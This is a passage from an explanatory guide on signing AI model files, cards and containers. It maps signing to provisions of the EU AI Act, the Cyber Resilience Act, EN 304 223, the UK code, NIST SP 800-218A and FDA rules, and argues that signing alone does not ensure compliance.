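2. The head of testing reads the report and signs the same file with a qualified electronic signature.
3. The company adds a qualified timestamp and stores everything with the technical documentation.

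A qualified signature may be more than Annex IV requires, but it avoids an argument about whether a cheaper one is enough.

A report with a wrong score, such as the publisher's 84%, would still give the authorities incorrect information, whoever signed it. Article 99(5) allows fines for this of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

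### Cybersecurity under Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Its dates moved with the others, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

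Signing helps protect against a pre-trained component that someone altered after its publisher signed it, but not against data poisoned before training or an applicant who words a loan application to mislead the model.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, suggests four yes-or-no checks: records of accuracy and its limits, robustness test reports, cybersecurity tests such as penetration tests, and an alert system for unusual behaviour. Someone then has to judge whether the protections are strong enough for the system's use. None of the four is a signature check. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* links containers to Article 15(1) because they provide a consistent, isolated environment. A signature can show that a company is using the container it tested, but any isolation comes from how the company runs the container.

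The Commission accepts certain European standards, called harmonized standards, as a way to show compliance. These should eventually make "appropriate" easier to interpret. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a cybersecurity guide, which it says is not legally binding.

### Duties of general-purpose model providers

The publisher of the example release has duties of its own if its model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that generates text usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The example model has 8 billion parameters, so it passes the threshold at about 2.1 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for its size. It would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk and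 adds security duties.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

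The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, if the provider has any. Signatories agree to protect their documentation from unintended changes and to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. A publisher that signs and keeps every version of its model card would already do much of this for the information on the card.

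The publisher may also need a contract with the example company. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider will get. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The contract is a good place to record the publisher's signing identity outside the hub.

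A signed card could also help the company limit its duties toward customers. If a customer buys its refund assistant and turns it into a loan scorer, Article 25 makes the customer the new provider, but the company still has to cooperate by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access. The company is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It can use a signed and timestamped card to show that this restriction was in place when the customer received the system.

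### When a model falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Whether the Act covers the example model depends on how it is supplied.

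| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The publisher gives away the nine files and doesn't earn money from them | Probably not, because this isn't a commercial activity |
| The company sells a program that runs the model on customers' laptops | Yes, to the whole product, including the model |
| The company runs the model on its own servers and customers use a website | Usually not, unless a product it sells needs the service to work |
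| A manufacturer builds the model into a medical device | No, because the EU's medical device rules apply instead |

The Act defines software as computer code, and it is debatable whether a file of weights is code. The question matters most to someone who sells weights without a program. In the laptop program, the integrity requirement covers stored data and configuration as well as programs, so it covers the weights whether or not they are code.

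Signing can help meet three requirements in Annex I. Part I(2)(f) requires the product to protect data, programs and configuration from unauthorized changes and to report corruption. Part II(1) requires a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Part II(7) requires a secure way to distribute updates. The Act doesn't prescribe signatures for any of them, though distributing unsigned updates over the internet would be hard to justify.

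Article 13(5) also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. Checking the publisher's signature and keeping a record of the result would be reasonable evidence of due diligence, but manufacturers should also check for known vulnerabilities and whether the publisher still maintains the model. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for ten years or for the product's support period, whichever is longer.

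The two Acts overlap for a high-risk system that is also a digital product. Under a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The company would still have to show that the loan scorer is accurate and robust.

Some standards that manufacturers need are unfinished. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), which would cover one type of AI product, was still a draft in July.

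### Hashes in the European standard and the UK code

Under provision 5.2.4-1.2 of EN 304 223, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so that recipients can verify the components' authenticity. Section 8.1.2 of the UK code has the same wording. In the example release, this wording clearly covers the weights, tokenizer and chat template.

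ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. Neither step makes it law. Its title page has the label "European Standard", while the draft for virtual assistants is a "Harmonised European Standard", which can give a product a presumption of legal compliance. The UK code is also voluntary, and "shall" in it marks only what a company must do to follow the code. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the government would soon update the code to match the standard. By May, the page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) listed no updates since the code was published.

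A hash on its own doesn't verify authenticity, as the Linux Mint attack showed. The guide that accompanies the standard partly addresses this for openly available models by suggesting that developers publish SHA-256 hashes on the model hub, their website and their Git repository (ETSI, 2025). An attacker would then have to change the hash in all three places, but customers would have to compare all three for every version.

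The code and the standard build on the 2023 guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. Those guidelines mentioned hashes or signatures, but unfortunately the code and the standard kept only the hashes. A publisher can provide both in `model.sig`, but should also publish the hashes on its website for customers who don't use `model_signing`.

Signing can help meet several other provisions of EN 304 223. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and have ways to track and authenticate them (5.2.1-1 and 5.2.1-2). Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3), and should log changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3). An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must record its reasons, assess the risks and share this documentation with users (5.2.3-2). A careful company could apply this last provision to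 any unsigned model, even though most publishers don't sign their models.

ETSI gives the example of a vendor that chooses a fraud-detection model because it raises fewer false alarms than its rivals, even though it has no model card. The vendor documents the comparison, scans the files for attacks that run during loading, tests the model's robustness and tries it first on low-risk cases. A signature would not have replaced any of these steps. The standard also requires developers and operators to run their own evaluations of any released model they plan to use (5.2.3-3), regardless of who signed it.

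The UK code may not cover hubs that only distribute other people's models, because it says that organizations which offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope. The example release is most exposed at such a hub, where an intruder could replace files for every customer.

### US and allied guidance, and medical devices

SP 800-218A goes further than the UK code. Its practice PS.2.1 recommends hashes or signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, which would include the model card. NIST wrote the guidance under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation didn't withdraw the guidance, which was always voluntary.

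Non-binding guidance from the NSA and allied agencies also supports signing. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, recommends digital signatures and checksums to verify the origin and integrity of each part of an AI system. *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, recommends signing the original dataset and having whoever changes it sign each revision. It also recommends signature schemes that resist quantum computers.

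The shared vision for AI-BOMs that the G7's cybersecurity working group set out in 2025 isn't binding either. A common list of contents would make AI-BOMs from different suppliers easier to compare, but a company would still need digests in them to match an entry to the file it is running.

US law is stricter for medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since 2023, their makers have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that devices check a signature, or a similar cryptographic code, on their software and updates, though the statute doesn't mention signatures.

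The FDA can also approve some changes to a medical device's AI model in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and the tests each one has to pass. For example, a manufacturer that plans to retrain its model every six months could record each new model's digest in the signed test results and have the device check that digest before installing the update. The manufacturer could then show that hospitals received the version it tested, though it would still have to show that the tests followed the plan.

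The FDA's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, are more direct than EU law about signatures made by build jobs. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, so a build job's signature doesn't qualify. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An employee's ordinary `model_signing` signature doesn't record that meaning.

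### Whether signing ensures compliance

Sylva, an open-source project that develops cloud software for telecom companies, is an example of what supporters of signing have in mind. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026), a guest post by two Sylva contributors, describes how the project started with supply-chain security and recently began preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act. By then it already required two approvals for major changes, scanned its container images, produced bills of materials and signed what passed. Telecom companies can verify its operating system images, including how the project built them. An organization like this has much of its evidence ready before a regulator asks for it, and can produce it again for each release with little work.

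Sylva's contributors don't claim that this makes them compliant. The project was signing its own software but hadn't finished build records for several types of artifact. Their hardest problem was packages that contain other people's images. Most of the open-source software they rely on is neither signed nor attested, so they scan it, fix what they can and sign a record of their own checks. A company that combines a model, adapter and serving image from three publishers will face the same problem.

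Signing protects integrity, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires, but signing alone does not satisfy that Act. The manufacturer also has to assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access and fix new flaws throughout the support period. A high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, so a signature is not enough to show compliance by this route.

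Signing is therefore not enough to comply with either Act. The loan scorer could pass every signature check while rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin and giving bank staff no practical way to overrule it. The AI Act also does not require cryptographic signing of the files. A provider could sign its test reports by hand and protect its models in some other way, though it would then have more trouble proving which files it had tested. A supplier that says signing "ensures compliance" should be able to name the provision it means and the evidence required. The table lists both for the three methods.

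| Method | Provisions it helps with | What else compliance needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model cards | AI Act: Annex IV(1)(a), (2)(g) and (3), Article 25(2) and Article 53. SP 800-218A: PS.2.1 | Accurate contents, test reports signed by the people responsible, and documents that a card doesn't replace, such as the risk management and monitoring plans |
| Signed containers | AI Act: Annex IV(1)(c) and Article 15. Cyber Resilience Act: Annex I, Part I(2)(f) and Part II(7). FDA guidance on software updates | Penetration tests, vulnerability fixes for the whole support period, access controls, and logs that link each decision to a container |
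| Component checks | EN 304 223: 5.2.1-2 and 5.2.4-1.2. UK code: 8.1.2. AI Act: Annex IV(2)(a) and Article 15. Cyber Resilience Act: Article 13(5) and Annex I, Part II(1) | Tests for poisoning that happened before signing, the company's own evaluations, a complete inventory, and documented reasons for using poorly secured components |
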